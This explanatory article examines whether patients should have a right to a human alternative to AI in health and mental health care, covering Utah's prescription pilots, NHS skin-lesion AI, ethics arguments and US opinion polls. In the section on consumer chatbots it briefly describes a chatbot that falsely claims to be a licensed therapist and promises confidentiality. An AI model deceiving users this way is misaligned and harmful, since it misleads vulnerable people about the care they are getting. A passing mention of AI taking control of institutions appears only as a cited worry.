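# A right to a human alternative when AI delivers health and mental health care

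## What a human alternative to AI care is

A human alternative to AI care is a qualified person who can provide the same care in place of an AI system when the patient asks for a person or the system fails. Whether patients should have a right to one has become a practical question in the last few years, as AI systems have taken on work that only clinicians used to do. They answer questions about symptoms, guide people through starting dialysis, renew prescriptions for high blood pressure and, in parts of England, rule out suspected skin cancer. Whether a patient who would prefer a person can get one depends largely on the kind of system and who runs it.

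### Four kinds of AI in care

Consumer chatbots such as ChatGPT answer questions about chest pain or panic attacks without any clinician taking part. The California Assembly's background paper *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025) lists medical and mental health help from such chatbots among applications outside the health care system.

Patient-facing AI run by a provider communicates with patients on behalf of a clinic, hospital or insurer. Hippocratic AI, an American company, makes voice agents for health care providers. One talks patients through the start of dialysis, and another gives people with chronic illness educational material and lifestyle tips. The company says it is not seeking to diagnose or prescribe. It intends the agents for work that doesn't require a license, though medical assistants and nurses often do it now.

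Some AI tools are visible only to the clinician. Ambient scribes listen to a consultation and draft the note, while OpenEvidence answers a doctor's clinical questions during the visit. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the state's medical licensing board, lists both as benefits available now. Prediction models are also in this category, and 65% of US hospitals used them in 2023, according to survey data that the California Assembly cites. AI that drafts replies to patients' messages for a clinician to approve before sending is a borderline case.

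In autonomous care, an AI system makes or carries out a clinical decision without a clinician approving it first. Skin Analytics's DERM, for example, assesses skin lesions in adults on the NHS's urgent referral route for suspected skin cancer. Stanciuc (2026), in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, reported that DERM was in use at 18 NHS trusts, the bodies that run public hospitals in England, and that it discharges people with harmless lesions without a dermatologist. NICE, which advises the NHS on which treatments to use, recommends DERM only conditionally in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). NHS England says in *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* that more evidence will be gathered over three years.

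Headlines don't reliably show whether an AI system is autonomous. Fortune (2026) used the words "no doctor required" to describe Utah's pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. Yet about three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded that a licensed practitioner still had to authorize every request, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* found doctors still in place after seven months. Throughout that time, patients dealt with the AI and a physician signed off on each request. The pilot becomes autonomous care only in its later phases, when renewals are checked after they are issued. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the state has four AI pilots and that two large health systems, Intermountain and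 University of Utah Health, have decided to sign on.

### Alternative, oversight, review and fallback

A human alternative is care that a person provides in place of an AI system at the patient's request, and preferring a person is reason enough to ask. People can be involved in AI care in other ways, most of which do little for a patient who wants to see someone. Human oversight means that a person supervises the system and can override it, whether or not the patient can reach that person. Human review is narrower, because the reviewer only re-examines a particular output or decision, before or after it takes effect, and does not provide the care. A fallback is the human service that takes over when the system fails, when it does not suit the case, or when the deployer (the clinic, hospital, insurer or company that put it into use) withdraws it.

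Access to a human doctor does not guarantee that the doctor will override the software. In a case the White House recounted in 2022, a hospital's software confused a woman's medication history with her dog's, and she could not get pain medication. Even after she tracked down the explanation herself, the doctors were afraid to override the system, and she went without pain relief.

This woman formally had human oversight, since doctors could have overruled the software. She did not have a working review, because nobody with the power to act on the error she had found reopened the decision. A fallback would have helped only if someone at the hospital had been willing to treat the output as a failure, and software that is running normally but producing a wrong result does not look like a failure from the outside. She also had no human alternative, because none of the doctors on hand would treat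 her pain on their own judgment.

A patient can also have a human alternative without anyone supervising the software. If one doctor had been free to take the patient's history afresh and prescribe, the patient would have had her alternative and her pain relief. The software would have gone on mixing up records for the next patient, because an alternative protects only the person who asks for it.

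Utah's agreement with Legion, a company whose AI renews maintenance psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, combines several of these arrangements. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a licensed physician must review each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and must agree with the AI more than 98% of the time. Physicians then review the next 1,000 retrospectively, with a 99% agreement threshold, and after that they check a random sample each month. None of this human review requires the patient to ask for it or meet the reviewer. The system must also pass the patient to a clinician immediately if it detects suicidality, signs of mania, severe adverse effects or pregnancy, or if the patient requests human review.

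The patient controls only that last trigger. It is also the closest thing in the agreement to a human alternative, though the wording leaves some doubt about how close. A clinician who only rechecks and confirms the AI's refusal has reviewed it. To provide an alternative, the clinician would have to take over the renewal, ask their own questions and decide.

According to Skin Analytics, NICE recommends that a dermatologist also review patients assessed by DERM who have skin type V or VI on the Fitzpatrick scale, the two darkest types. These patients get the review whether or not they want it, and the rule gives patients with lighter skin no way to request one.

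The confusion matters in practice because people can mistake an assurance about one arrangement for an assurance about another. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the Doctronic pilot, which it had learned of only after the launch, and called for its immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician reviews every refill in phase one. That is a fair answer to a concern about safety, but the review doesn't give patients a person to talk to.

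### Where the idea comes from

The fullest early statement of this idea is the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published in 2022 after a year of public engagement. The last of its five principles, "human alternatives, consideration, and fallback", has two parts. First, people should be able to opt out of an automated system in favor of a human alternative "where appropriate", which depends on what someone could reasonably expect in the setting, and they should not be disadvantaged for doing so. Second, they should have timely access to a person who can put things right if the system fails, makes an error or reaches a decision they want to contest. The *Blueprint* cites everyday precedents, such as dialing zero for an operator or finding the building manager when the card reader will not open the door.

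The Blueprint goes further for health care, which it classes as a sensitive domain. Under it, automated systems could not intervene directly in high-risk situations, including medical care, without human consideration. Taken literally, that would rule out discharging a patient based on DERM's assessment alone. Operators would also have to publish figures on who chooses the human alternative and on average and maximum waits for human consideration.

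The Blueprint was a policy paper and was never binding. Its influence came through a 2023 executive order and the accompanying guidance to federal agencies. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Blueprint is now on an archived White House site, under a banner marking it as historical material.

European work on the question started from medical consent. The Oviedo Convention, a biomedicine treaty of the Council of Europe (a human rights organization separate from the European Union), permits an intervention only after the patient gives free and informed consent. The Council of Europe's *Report on the Application of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2024) applies this to AI, saying that patients need to be able to accept or refuse it in their care, and to seek a second opinion without it, "where possible".

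The Council of Europe's report notes that patients cannot really withhold consent when care without AI is hard to find, or when a clinician relies on the system so heavily that they can no longer provide care without it. It also warns of a two-tier system, with human doctors for wealthier patients and chatbots for everyone else. The right to consent lets patients refuse AI care but does not by itself oblige anyone to offer an alternative, and philosophers dispute whether patients are owed one. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights does call for an alternative, but neither it nor the Council of Europe's report is legally binding.

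More recent pressure has come largely from the workers who would provide the human alternative. In The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026), call-center nurses at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, complained that workplace surveillance and AI put speed and savings ahead of quality and safety. In *Mental Health Workers Say Algorithmic Triage Is Hurting Patients*, Romeo (2026) linked reduced triage staffing and growing use of AI to dangerous delays and missed diagnoses, and described workers seeking safeguards through union bargaining and legislation. California's legislature took up several bills on AI in health care this year. In *Growing use of AI tools has some medical providers on edge*, Bye (2026) noted that these bills raised questions about the rights of patients, workers and hospitals.

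These workers have jobs at stake, and their testimony does not measure how often patients are harmed. But they are well placed to notice when a patient needs a person and no one is available.

Civil liberties groups have approached the issue through privacy and regulation. When the US health department asked how to speed up the use of AI in clinical care, EPIC urged it, in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), to make speed a lower priority and promote protections for patients.

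### The parts of the right, and who owes it

A right to a human alternative has four parts, and each is of little use without the ones before it. The first is notice, because a patient who does not know that AI is involved, or that a person is available, will not ask for one. The second is refusal, or opt-out, which must not carry penalties such as a much longer wait. The third is handover, which transfers the patient to a person along with the relevant information, so that someone in distress does not have to start again. The fourth is the person, who needs the skill to provide the care, the authority to depart from the system's output, and enough time. The woman with the dog's medication history did reach doctors, but they lacked that authority, or the confidence that they had it.

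When a provider deploys patient-facing AI, it is fairly clear that the provider would owe the patient all this. It has the patient's record and usually employs people who did the job before. For example, a hospital that uses a voice agent to prepare patients for dialysis still has nurses who know about dialysis.

A request for a human alternative is more unusual when only clinicians see an AI tool, because the patient already has a human clinician and is asking that person to work without the tool. The duty to comply would therefore fall on the clinician and the hospital. The likely weakness is lack of notice, since a patient can go through a whole admission without learning that a prediction model was in use.

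For autonomous care, the claim is again against the deployer, but deployers differ. An NHS trust using DERM is part of a service that has dermatologists. In the Utah pilots, the company itself treats the patient, and the state has waived the rules that would otherwise keep AI from handling prescriptions, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Access to a person therefore depends heavily on the terms of each pilot and on what the company chooses to offer. Nolla Health, which has state authorization for an AI that issues first-time acne prescriptions, says patients can message a licensed physician at any time at no extra cost, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). Many clinics offer less access than that, but being able to message a physician does not guarantee that the physician will examine the patient's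 skin and take over the prescribing.

The consumer chatbot is the hardest case because it is unclear whether anyone owes the user care. The company has not taken the user on as a patient and has no clinician available to do so. American health law mostly depends on other factors. According to EPIC, the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, covers health care entities and their business associates, and whether software counts as a medical device depends partly on its intended use and how its maker markets it. The Council of Europe included apps that patients use on their own in the scope of its report, but it assigns the resulting duties to health professionals and health care providers, which a person using a chatbot alone does not have.

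Users may not even get accurate notice that they are dealing with an AI. One harm EPIC describes is a chatbot that claims to be a licensed therapist and promises confidentiality, which leaves the user believing they already have the human alternative.

The company also has no human version of the same care to supply, because no therapist is free of charge and available at three in the morning for as long as the conversation lasts. The most a user could realistically claim from the company is a good referral to a crisis line or clinic that it does not control, and the value of the referral depends on the quality of that service. The Utah Department of Commerce estimates that up to 500,000 state residents lack adequate access to behavioral health care. If one of them turns to a chatbot because there is no one else, a right to a person instead of the AI would have to be a claim on the health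 system or the state, which is hard to distinguish from a right to health care.

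## Arguments for and against a right to human care

Patients of a clinic or hospital at least have someone to ask for a human alternative, but whether the provider owes them one has to be argued. In 2020, Thomas Ploug, a Danish philosopher, and Søren Holm, a doctor and philosopher, published an argument that later writers still start from. They held that patients should be able to withdraw from AI diagnosis and treatment planning and have physicians do both, but not to insist on equipment with no AI in it. They based this on the physician's role in forming and acting on a patient's values, the bias and opacity of AI systems, and rational concern about how medical AI will affect society.

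### Three grounds for refusing AI

The argument from values has three premises. Patients are entitled to form their own preferences about care and to act on them. Physicians help them do so by finding out what matters to each patient and explaining the options with that in mind. An AI system working alone does not give this help. It follows that a patient may refuse a diagnosis or treatment plan that an AI system produces by itself.

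Holm argues in *AI in medicine* that AI advice usually rests on a fixed and unstated ranking of interests, while patients rank their interests differently. IBM's Watson for Oncology, for example, favored the cancer treatments most likely to prolong life over those most likely to preserve its quality. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, is not much worried by this example, because textbooks also have values built into them and a clinician who knows what the system favors can still discuss the options with the patient. That is a good answer when there is such a clinician, but it doesn't help a patient whose plan comes straight from the software, which is the case the argument was about.

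The argument from bias and opacity starts from patients' right not to get worse care because of their race, sex or income. AI systems sometimes treat groups unequally without justification, and their opacity makes it hard for the patient or physician to tell whether this has happened in a given case. On this argument, patients should therefore be free to refuse the risk. Ploug and Holm (2023), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, give the example of a widely used algorithm that selected patients for a program of extra support. Correcting its racial bias would have raised the share of Black patients in the program from 17.7% to 46.5%.

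Hatherley calls this a double standard, since clinicians are biased too and nobody expects them to warn patients about it. Ploug and Holm had already argued that training, teamwork, consent rules and the fear of lawsuits restrain clinicians' biases, and that AI is not yet under the same restraints. Hatherley replies that most of these pressures also apply to AI systems and the companies that make them, and that they haven't worked especially well on clinicians. Whether the software or the doctor is more biased is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between hospitals, so bias cannot support a general right to avoid AI.

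An opt-out is also an odd remedy for a biased system. The hospital should fix the system or withdraw it for everyone, instead of leaving each patient to opt out. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* similarly argues that a patient's consent does not make it acceptable to use a tool that the physician has good reason to think is faulty.

The arguments from values and bias mainly support what Hatherley calls the weak right, which is to refuse care that AI carries out entirely. The strong right is to refuse care in which AI plays any part, including a prediction model that a doctor glances at. Ploug and Holm base the strong right on the premise that people have a right to act on rational concerns about society's future. They count a concern as rational if the person can explain consistently how society might end up in a bad state, and if the explanation fits the scientific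 evidence and what a group of informed people could reasonably believe. In their view, the worries that AI may outmatch physicians, that a few companies may monopolize diagnosis, and that AI may take control of key institutions all pass this test. They conclude that patients with such worries are entitled to refuse AI in their own care, even when a physician is in charge.

The same test would justify a right to refuse many other things. Hatherley gives the example of managed care, the American system in which insurers hold down costs by controlling treatment. People have had rational concerns about its effect on society for decades, yet no one thinks these concerns give a patient the right to be treated outside it. Ploug and Holm have since described their right as a political one, which protects the patient as a citizen as well as a patient. This explains why a doctor shouldn't judge the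 refusal by its medical merits. But citizens also have political objections to managed care, so describing the right as political doesn't make it any narrower.

### Pluralism instead of rational concern

A reply in the same journal, also in 2020, accepted the right but rejected this defense of it. The reply argues that hospitals should not judge a patient's ideology or religion, which they would have to do to decide whether the patient's concern is rational. It bases the right on social pluralism and individual autonomy instead. On this view, a patient who distrusts AI for religious reasons has the same right as one whose distrust comes from reading the literature on monopolies. *The Right to Refuse AI* (2026) also appeals to pluralism, and its grounds for refusal include protecting the environment, which is unrelated to how well the AI performs.

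A right that anyone can claim for any reason needs limits, and the reply sets at least three. The right gives way when honoring it would conflict with a physician's obligation not to cause unnecessary harm or provide futile treatment, when implementing it would cost too much, or when recognizing it would deprive other patients of their own right to adequate health care.

Cost and the needs of other patients can limit a right to human care separately, though the two limits are easy to confuse. A hospital might be able to afford a human alternative but have only one dermatologist, so an hour spent with a patient who refuses AI would be unavailable to someone with a suspected melanoma.

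This version of the right seems easier to defend than the other, because nobody has to decide which fears are reasonable. It is also weaker, because all its limits depend on facts that change as AI improves and staffing adapts.

### A second opinion, perhaps from another machine

Ploug and Holm themselves came to think that refusal was a poor protection against AI's mistakes. A patient who refuses AI gives up its benefits along with its risks, and does nothing to correct the error or bias itself. As the benefits grow, people will also stop refusing, much as they agree to consent forms out of habit to get what lies behind them. Ploug and Holm therefore propose a right to a second opinion, with this argument:

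1. People have a right to protect themselves effectively against harm.
2. AI will inevitably harm some patients through inaccurate or biased decisions.
3. Informed consent and the right to withdraw from AI protect patients less effectively than a second opinion would.
4. A second opinion is an effective protection against some of this harm.
5. There are no compelling reasons against introducing the right.

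Physicians also harm patients through inaccurate and biased decisions, so inaccuracy and bias alone don't justify singling out AI. One reason to single it out is that a locked model, which has stopped learning, repeats its mistake whenever it gets the same data, whereas a patient can ask a physician to reconsider. Another is that physicians who work with AI tend to accept its output (automation bias) and may over time lose the skill to work without it, so they are no longer an independent check.

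Ploug and Holm would accept a second opinion from either a physician or another AI system. A physician could explain the diagnosis, and patients may trust a person more. But physicians are expensive and busy, and their opinions will be less useful if automation bias and deskilling spread. An AI system could also respond fast enough for acute care, where time pressure makes automation bias more likely and patients currently cannot get a second opinion. Ploug and Holm lean towards letting the patient choose, but accept that the evidence may one day favor offering only the AI opinion.

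The Royal Society of Medicine's 2025 paper *The need for patient rights in AI-driven healthcare* calls for a set of individual patient rights. It argues that patients should be able to ask why the AI reached its result, consent to its use or later withdraw that consent, and get a second opinion. They should also be able to refuse a diagnosis or screening that uses public data about them without their permission. The paper criticizes the European Union's AI Act, which regulates medical AI according to its risk, for ignoring differences between patients' preferences, overlooking long-term effects and leaving patients without a say.

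None of these four rights guarantees care from a human. If a patient withdraws consent to AI, the care they get instead depends on the provider. Holm's own list goes further and includes a right to receive "human only" care.

### Would a second AI system do?

Whether the alternative to an AI system must be a person depends on why the patient wants one. Someone who only fears a wrong diagnosis might be well served by another AI system, provided it is independent of the first. Ploug and Holm admit that what counts as independent still has to be defined. Two companies' models may have learned from much the same data, and even unrelated models can agree on a wrong answer if they read the same faulty record. In one case, a hospital's software confused a woman's medication history with her dog's. A second system would have found the dog's drugs in her file too, unless it asked her what she was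 taking.

Two systems can also disagree, and then someone has to decide which to follow. Most patients cannot do this alone, so even with a right to a machine's second opinion, they may still need a physician in the cases where that opinion is useful.

A patient who wants an explanation is harder to satisfy. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, list questions that patients could reasonably ask, such as why the doctor followed the AI's advice, which alternatives the doctor considered, and why a neighbor with the same symptoms got a different diagnosis. The usual methods for explaining AI mostly show which input features affect a model's output in general, not why a particular patient has one disease rather than another.

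That criticism fits image classifiers better than large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* (Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models can propose competing diagnoses. They can also discuss those diagnoses in ordinary words, so the gap has narrowed. But a patient who asks "why did you follow that advice?" wants an answer from whoever is responsible for the decision, and another AI system isn't responsible for it.

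A second AI system also doesn't address some patients' reasons for wanting a human. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* describes a proposed EU charter of digital patients' rights that lists meaningful human contact separately from freedom from automated medical decisions. A second AI reading, even an accurate one, can't replace that contact. For a patient who refuses AI out of concern for society, a second system would add to the use of AI they object to.

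### Refusing AI and demanding a person

In medical ethics, patients have a firm right to refuse treatment but a much weaker right to choose an alternative. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* reports that NHS patients can refuse treatment for any reason, but professionals decide how to process samples, which tests to run and which treatments to offer. A patient can refuse a biopsy, but it is less clear that they can agree to one and then refuse to let AI analyze the slides.

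Temsah and colleagues treat a patient's request to keep AI out of their care, or their data out of a vendor's hands, as a negative claim that can carry a lot of weight. A request for a separate service without AI is harder to justify because it is a positive claim on staff, time and infrastructure. They compare AI to a trainee who takes part in an operation, where patients have a recognized interest in knowing who is involved, especially when it affects responsibility or trust. They think clinicians should honor a refusal where that is safe and feasible, and should not penalize the patient for it, but that a hospital need not maintain a full parallel pathway.

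The natural reply is that a right to refuse means something only when a clinically reasonable alternative exists, as Yu (2026) holds in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*. One respondent to a pilot survey, *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, said that without a suitable and equally available option "it's not really a right that can be enacted." This reply rightly shows that patients need an alternative, but not that anyone has to supply one.

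Ploug and Holm's argument has the same gap, but they deal with it better. They concede that a right to protect oneself does not by itself oblige a health service to set anything up. But that right also does not entail informed consent, which requires doctors to explain procedures and offer choices. Medicine accepts informed consent because it is a workable way to protect patients' rights, and a health service could adopt a human alternative for the same reason. Whether it should depends partly on how well the alternative works and what it displaces.

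It also matters whether the provider itself removed the human option. A hospital that replaces the nurses who prepare patients for dialysis with a voice agent takes away an option its patients had. Asking it to keep a nurse available is a smaller demand than asking a clinic to create a service it never offered.

### When the AI is better

If the AI system is more accurate than the physician, a patient who asks for the physician is asking for worse care. Ploug and Holm argue that patients should have a right to be offered a decision made by AI alone when it is likely to turn out better, even if no physician can explain it. They describe it as a counterpart to the right under EU data protection law not to be subject to such decisions.

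The standard reply is that adults with capacity may choose worse care. Many respondents to the *PEG-AI* survey would let patients reject AI even when doing so was unwise, though one compared such patients to people who oppose vaccines. The reply is sound when a patient simply refuses AI, since the doctor doesn't have to do anything, but a patient who requests a human alternative is asking a physician to deliver the worse care. The 2020 reply's limit on unnecessary harm is meant for that situation.

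How often the limit applies depends on how much less accurate the physician is than the AI. Doctors regularly prescribe a slightly less effective drug because a patient prefers its side effects, and people generally don't consider this unnecessary harm. Offering a physician who is slightly less accurate than the AI seems no different. But offering a physician at all becomes hard to defend if the physician misses many cancers that the software would catch. A patient's autonomy also doesn't settle the matter when a parent refuses AI on behalf of a child.

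An AI system that is better on average may also not be better for everyone. Temsah and colleagues point out that people from groups underrepresented in a model's training or validation data may have good reason to doubt that it works for them, so their refusal can be a rational response to limited evidence. This argument gets weaker with every good study of how a system performs in such groups. Patients in general do seem to care about performance. In the choice experiment in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, it influenced choices at least as much as clinician oversight did.

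### What the human option costs other patients

Hatherley argues that as AI becomes part of X-ray, MRI and ECG machines, a hospital that honored every refusal of AI would have to run two sets of equipment and take the money from other care. Ploug and Holm respond that patients could then ask only for less AI, which Hatherley thinks would remove the substance of the right. The example is a weaker objection than it appears, because Ploug and Holm mainly wanted a physician to make the diagnosis and the treatment plan, and a physician can do that with an image from a machine that has AI inside it.

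Staffing is the more serious cost. A hospital that offers human diagnosis must keep trained, practised staff on the rota, however few patients ask for them. The cost per patient therefore rises as fewer patients choose this option, so a right that is cheap while humans provide most care could become expensive as AI takes over. The staff also get less practice as demand falls. A respondent to the *PEG-AI* survey worried that people able to report scans without AI would become deskilled or unavailable.

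The cost argument bears more on how far the right should extend than on whether it should exist. Letting a patient decline AI note-taking costs little because the doctor is in the room anyway, but staffing every overnight triage line with a nurse costs a great deal. AI may also save money, and a health service could spend some of it on keeping people available, although nothing obliges it to. Charging patients for the human option would protect the budget but create the two-tier system that the Council of Europe warned about.

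### Patients who prefer a machine

Some patients would rather deal with a machine. The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, argues that laws against AI diagnosis or therapy infringe these patients' autonomy and may shield existing providers from competition. It singles out counseling, where some people want a listener without a therapist's political views, or feel less inhibited with AI because they expect no judgment. It accepts that AI's lack of empathy and nuance is a major drawback in counseling. It does support laws that require providers to disclose their use of AI.

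This is a strong objection to bans, and anyone who bases the right to human care on autonomy should accept it, because a patient's reasons for wanting a machine deserve as much respect as another's reasons for refusing one. But patients who are offered a human alternative can still choose the AI. The right to human care conflicts with that choice only where the law makes human involvement compulsory, or where the duty to keep a person available makes an AI service too expensive to run. The second kind of conflict would do the most harm in places that had no clinician to begin with.

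Both sides of this dispute think of the patient as someone who chooses. In *The Duty to Care*, Tamar Tavory of Bar-Ilan University and a co-author object that patients are often anxious, confused or impaired, and depend on professionals to look after them. Yu adds that unconscious patients, young children and people with delirium may be unable to exercise such rights on their own, and that taking time to offer a choice in an emergency may do harm. A right that begins with a request is of little use to these patients, who need a provider that brings in a person without waiting for them to ask.

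### If AI becomes more accurate and fairer than clinicians

If AI systems were more accurate and less biased than clinicians, the argument from bias would favor AI care, since a patient who feared discrimination would have reason to ask for it. The systems would still be opaque. They would also still make some errors, because a system can outperform every clinician and be wrong about a particular patient. These problems are enough to support a right to a second opinion, but another AI system could often provide it.

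The argument from values would still hold in part, because a more accurate diagnosis does not establish what the patient would want done. The argument supports giving patients a physician to decide with, but it gives no reason to have a physician read the scan. It also assumes that AI will stay bad at helping people work out what they want, which may turn out to be false.

The argument from rational concern about society would still apply and might even grow stronger, because one of the original worries was that AI would outmatch physicians. The objection that this argument justifies refusing far too many things would also still apply.

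The arguments from pluralism and autonomy depend least on how well AI performs. Holm assumes that AI is at least as good as the average professional and still concludes that a system with no "human only" option restricts patients' liberty. However, these arguments would support a narrower right as AI's lead in accuracy grew and human skills became scarcer. A conversation with a physician who has the authority to decide would remain fairly cheap and safe to offer, but it would become steadily harder to justify having people redo technical work that AI does better, especially when other patients were waiting for the same people.

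## What patients say in surveys and choose in experiments

The cost of a right to human care and the number of people it would help depend on how many patients would use it. Opinion polls give only a rough idea. Most cover whether people accept AI in their care, with or without a clinician checking it, and very few cover whether people would want a person instead. Experiments give a better idea because participants have to choose, though often between two versions of AI care.

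### Pew's survey, task by task

The most detailed recent poll is by the Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan American research organization, which surveyed 3,488 US adults from June 22 to 28, 2026. The respondents belong to a panel that Pew recruits by sampling addresses nationwide. The margin of error is 1.8 percentage points.

Pew asked people whether they would accept AI doing each of eight tasks alone, accept it only with a final human review, or reject any use of AI. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, report that translating for patients was the most acceptable task: 26% would let AI do it alone, another 52% would accept it with human review, and 12% wanted no AI. Solid majorities would also accept AI for scheduling. About half or more would let AI analyze or explain scans and lab results if a human reviewed the work. Deciding insurance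 claims was the least acceptable task, with 46% wanting no AI and only 5% willing to let it decide alone. Few people wanted AI to make diagnoses alone.

Patients are least willing to let AI decide insurance claims, even though they rarely meet whoever decides them. This suggests that people don't object to AI only because they would miss human contact. A more likely reason is that the decision can go against them, and they want someone to be accountable for it.

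Pew also asked how people would feel if their own doctor used AI for things like diagnoses and treatments, and 60% said they would be uncomfortable, 30% said they would be comfortable and 10% were unsure. Pew's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 53% think they have little say, or none, in a provider's decision to use AI when treating them. Asked which of two statements was closer to their view, 63% said they would like more say and 21% said they were comfortable with the say they had.

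Comfort with a doctor's use of AI varies considerably between groups. In *Appendix* (Pasquini, 2026), 39% of Asian adults are comfortable with it, compared with 31% of White adults, 30% of Black adults and 24% of Hispanic adults. Men are more comfortable than women, by 36% to 24%. Adults under 30 are the least comfortable age group, at 23%, compared with 34% of people aged 65 and over. The share of adults under 30 who expect AI to make patients' health outcomes worse has also risen, from 29% in 2022 to 45% now.

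The gap by income is wider. According to *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026), 43% of higher-income adults are comfortable with AI in their diagnosis and treatment, compared with 22% of lower-income adults. Yam and colleagues found a gap for routine work too, with 86% of upper-income adults willing to accept AI for prescription refills, with or without review, compared with 59% of lower-income adults.

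If clinics charge extra to see a person, many of the people who are most uneasy about AI will not be able to afford it.

Answers to the question about control also differ by race. About 60% of White adults think they have little or no say over AI in their care, compared with 43% of Black, 42% of Asian and 40% of Hispanic adults. The reason is unclear. White adults may actually have less influence over their doctors' use of AI, but it seems more likely that patients of all races have similar influence and White adults rate it lower.

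### Gallup, Ohio State and ARISE

Gallup published a more encouraging result for AI in November 2026. *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that over half of US adults would be comfortable with AI tools making diagnosis or treatment decisions, but only if a clinician can review and override them. The poll covered more than 5,000 adults and 1,000 primary care clinicians, according to the Taiwanese news report *蓋洛普最新民調* (葉, 2026). Nearly half of the adults said a clinician's involvement would make them much more comfortable, which mattered more than privacy, safety or cost.

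In *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect*, Yesil (2026) reports that 36% of the clinicians think their patients are comfortable with AI-driven decisions, 20 points below the share of patients who say they are. Some of the gap may exist because the clinicians, unlike the patients, were picturing AI that nobody could override. But if clinicians do underestimate their patients' acceptance, they may avoid mentioning AI for fear of refusals that most patients wouldn't make.

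In two polls by Ohio State University's Wexner Medical Center, the share of adults open to the use of AI in their care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in January 2026. The polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,007 people for the second poll, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, so the fall is probably more than chance. The share who think AI can make health care more efficient also fell, from 64% to 55%. HealthDay (2026) quotes a news release in which Ravi Tripathi, the medical center's chief informatics officer, attributes the decline to the normal cycle of hype around a new technology and expects support to recover over the next two to five years. He may be right, but the poll did not test his explanation.

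The lowest figure comes from ARISE, a research network that studies AI in medicine. *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports a nationally weighted survey, led from Stanford, in which only about a quarter of US adults were comfortable with health care providers using AI. Political affiliation, insurance status and overall health made no statistically significant difference. Education did make a difference, with 46.3% of college graduates favoring physicians' use of AI for second opinions, compared with 14.6% of people without a high school diploma.

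Trust was also higher among people who had already used AI for health care. Of these, 36.6% had a lot or a great deal of trust in it to interpret lab or imaging results, compared with 10.4% of people who had not used it. Handler and colleagues point out that using AI may make people trust it, or people who already trust it may be more likely to use it. Only the first explanation would imply that patients' objections will fade as AI spreads.

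### Why the polls seem to conflict

In polls, the share of Americans who appear to accept AI in their care ranges from a quarter to more than half, but the questions were about different things.

| Poll | What people were responding to | Favorable answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vaidya, on Gallup | AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions that a clinician can review and override | Over half comfortable |
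| SSRS, for Ohio State | AI being used as part of their care | 42% open |
| Pew Research Center | Their doctor using AI for things like diagnoses and treatments | 30% comfortable |
| Handler and colleagues, for ARISE | Health care providers using AI | About 25% comfortable |

The most surprising contrast is between the Gallup and Pew polls. The AI in Gallup's question makes the decision, yet it got far more support than a doctor who only uses AI in Pew's. This is probably because the clinician in Gallup's question can override the AI, a power that Pew's question on comfort doesn't mention. Other results from the same two polls support this explanation. In Gallup's, trust in AI to choose drugs or read medical images fell sharply when no clinician was involved. In Pew's, about half or more accepted AI for scans and lab results once human review was one of the options, though 60% of the same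 sample were uncomfortable with their doctor using AI for diagnosis and treatment.

The answer options also affect the results. A quarter of ARISE respondents were comfortable with their provider using AI and nearly a third were neutral, so at most around four in ten were uncomfortable. Pew reported comfortable, uncomfortable and unsure but no neutral answer, so its 60% who were uncomfortable presumably included some people who would have picked a midpoint. Many ARISE respondents had no settled view, with 44% neutral about physicians getting second opinions from AI. Pushing these people to take a side in a poll will overstate either opposition or support.

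Ohio State's question is the vaguest. AI that is "part of" someone's care might be booking appointments or taking notes, which people mind less than diagnosis. This probably explains why Ohio State's figure is higher than Pew's, but it can't explain the fall since 2024, because the poll repeated the question. Pew found that the public's overall view of AI's effect on patients' health had hardly changed since 2022, with 37% expecting better outcomes and 36% worse. Support for AI may be falling, but the evidence is mixed.

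Surveys of patients outside the United States can give different results. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* found that 62% of 12,652 hospital patients were positive about facilities using AI to assist in diagnosis. The word "assist" implies that a clinician remains in charge, so this result is closer to Gallup's than to Pew's. Knowledge of AI made a large difference here too, with 79.7% of self-described experts positive, compared with 46.2% of people who said they knew nothing about it.

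### Wanting review, wanting a say and wanting a person

People who want review accept AI doing the work if a clinician can correct it. A hospital could satisfy the majority in Gallup's survey by having a physician sign off on every AI decision, as in the first phase of Utah's prescription pilot with Doctronic, but this would not give patients a person to talk to.

The best evidence that patients want to decide whether AI is used in their care is Pew's survey, in which 63% of respondents said they would like more say. But Pew did not ask what they would do with it. Some may want to be able to refuse AI, some may only want their doctor to ask first, and others may want AI that their hospital refuses to use. The result supports giving patients a choice about AI, but it supports a human alternative only to the extent that patients would use that choice to ask for one.

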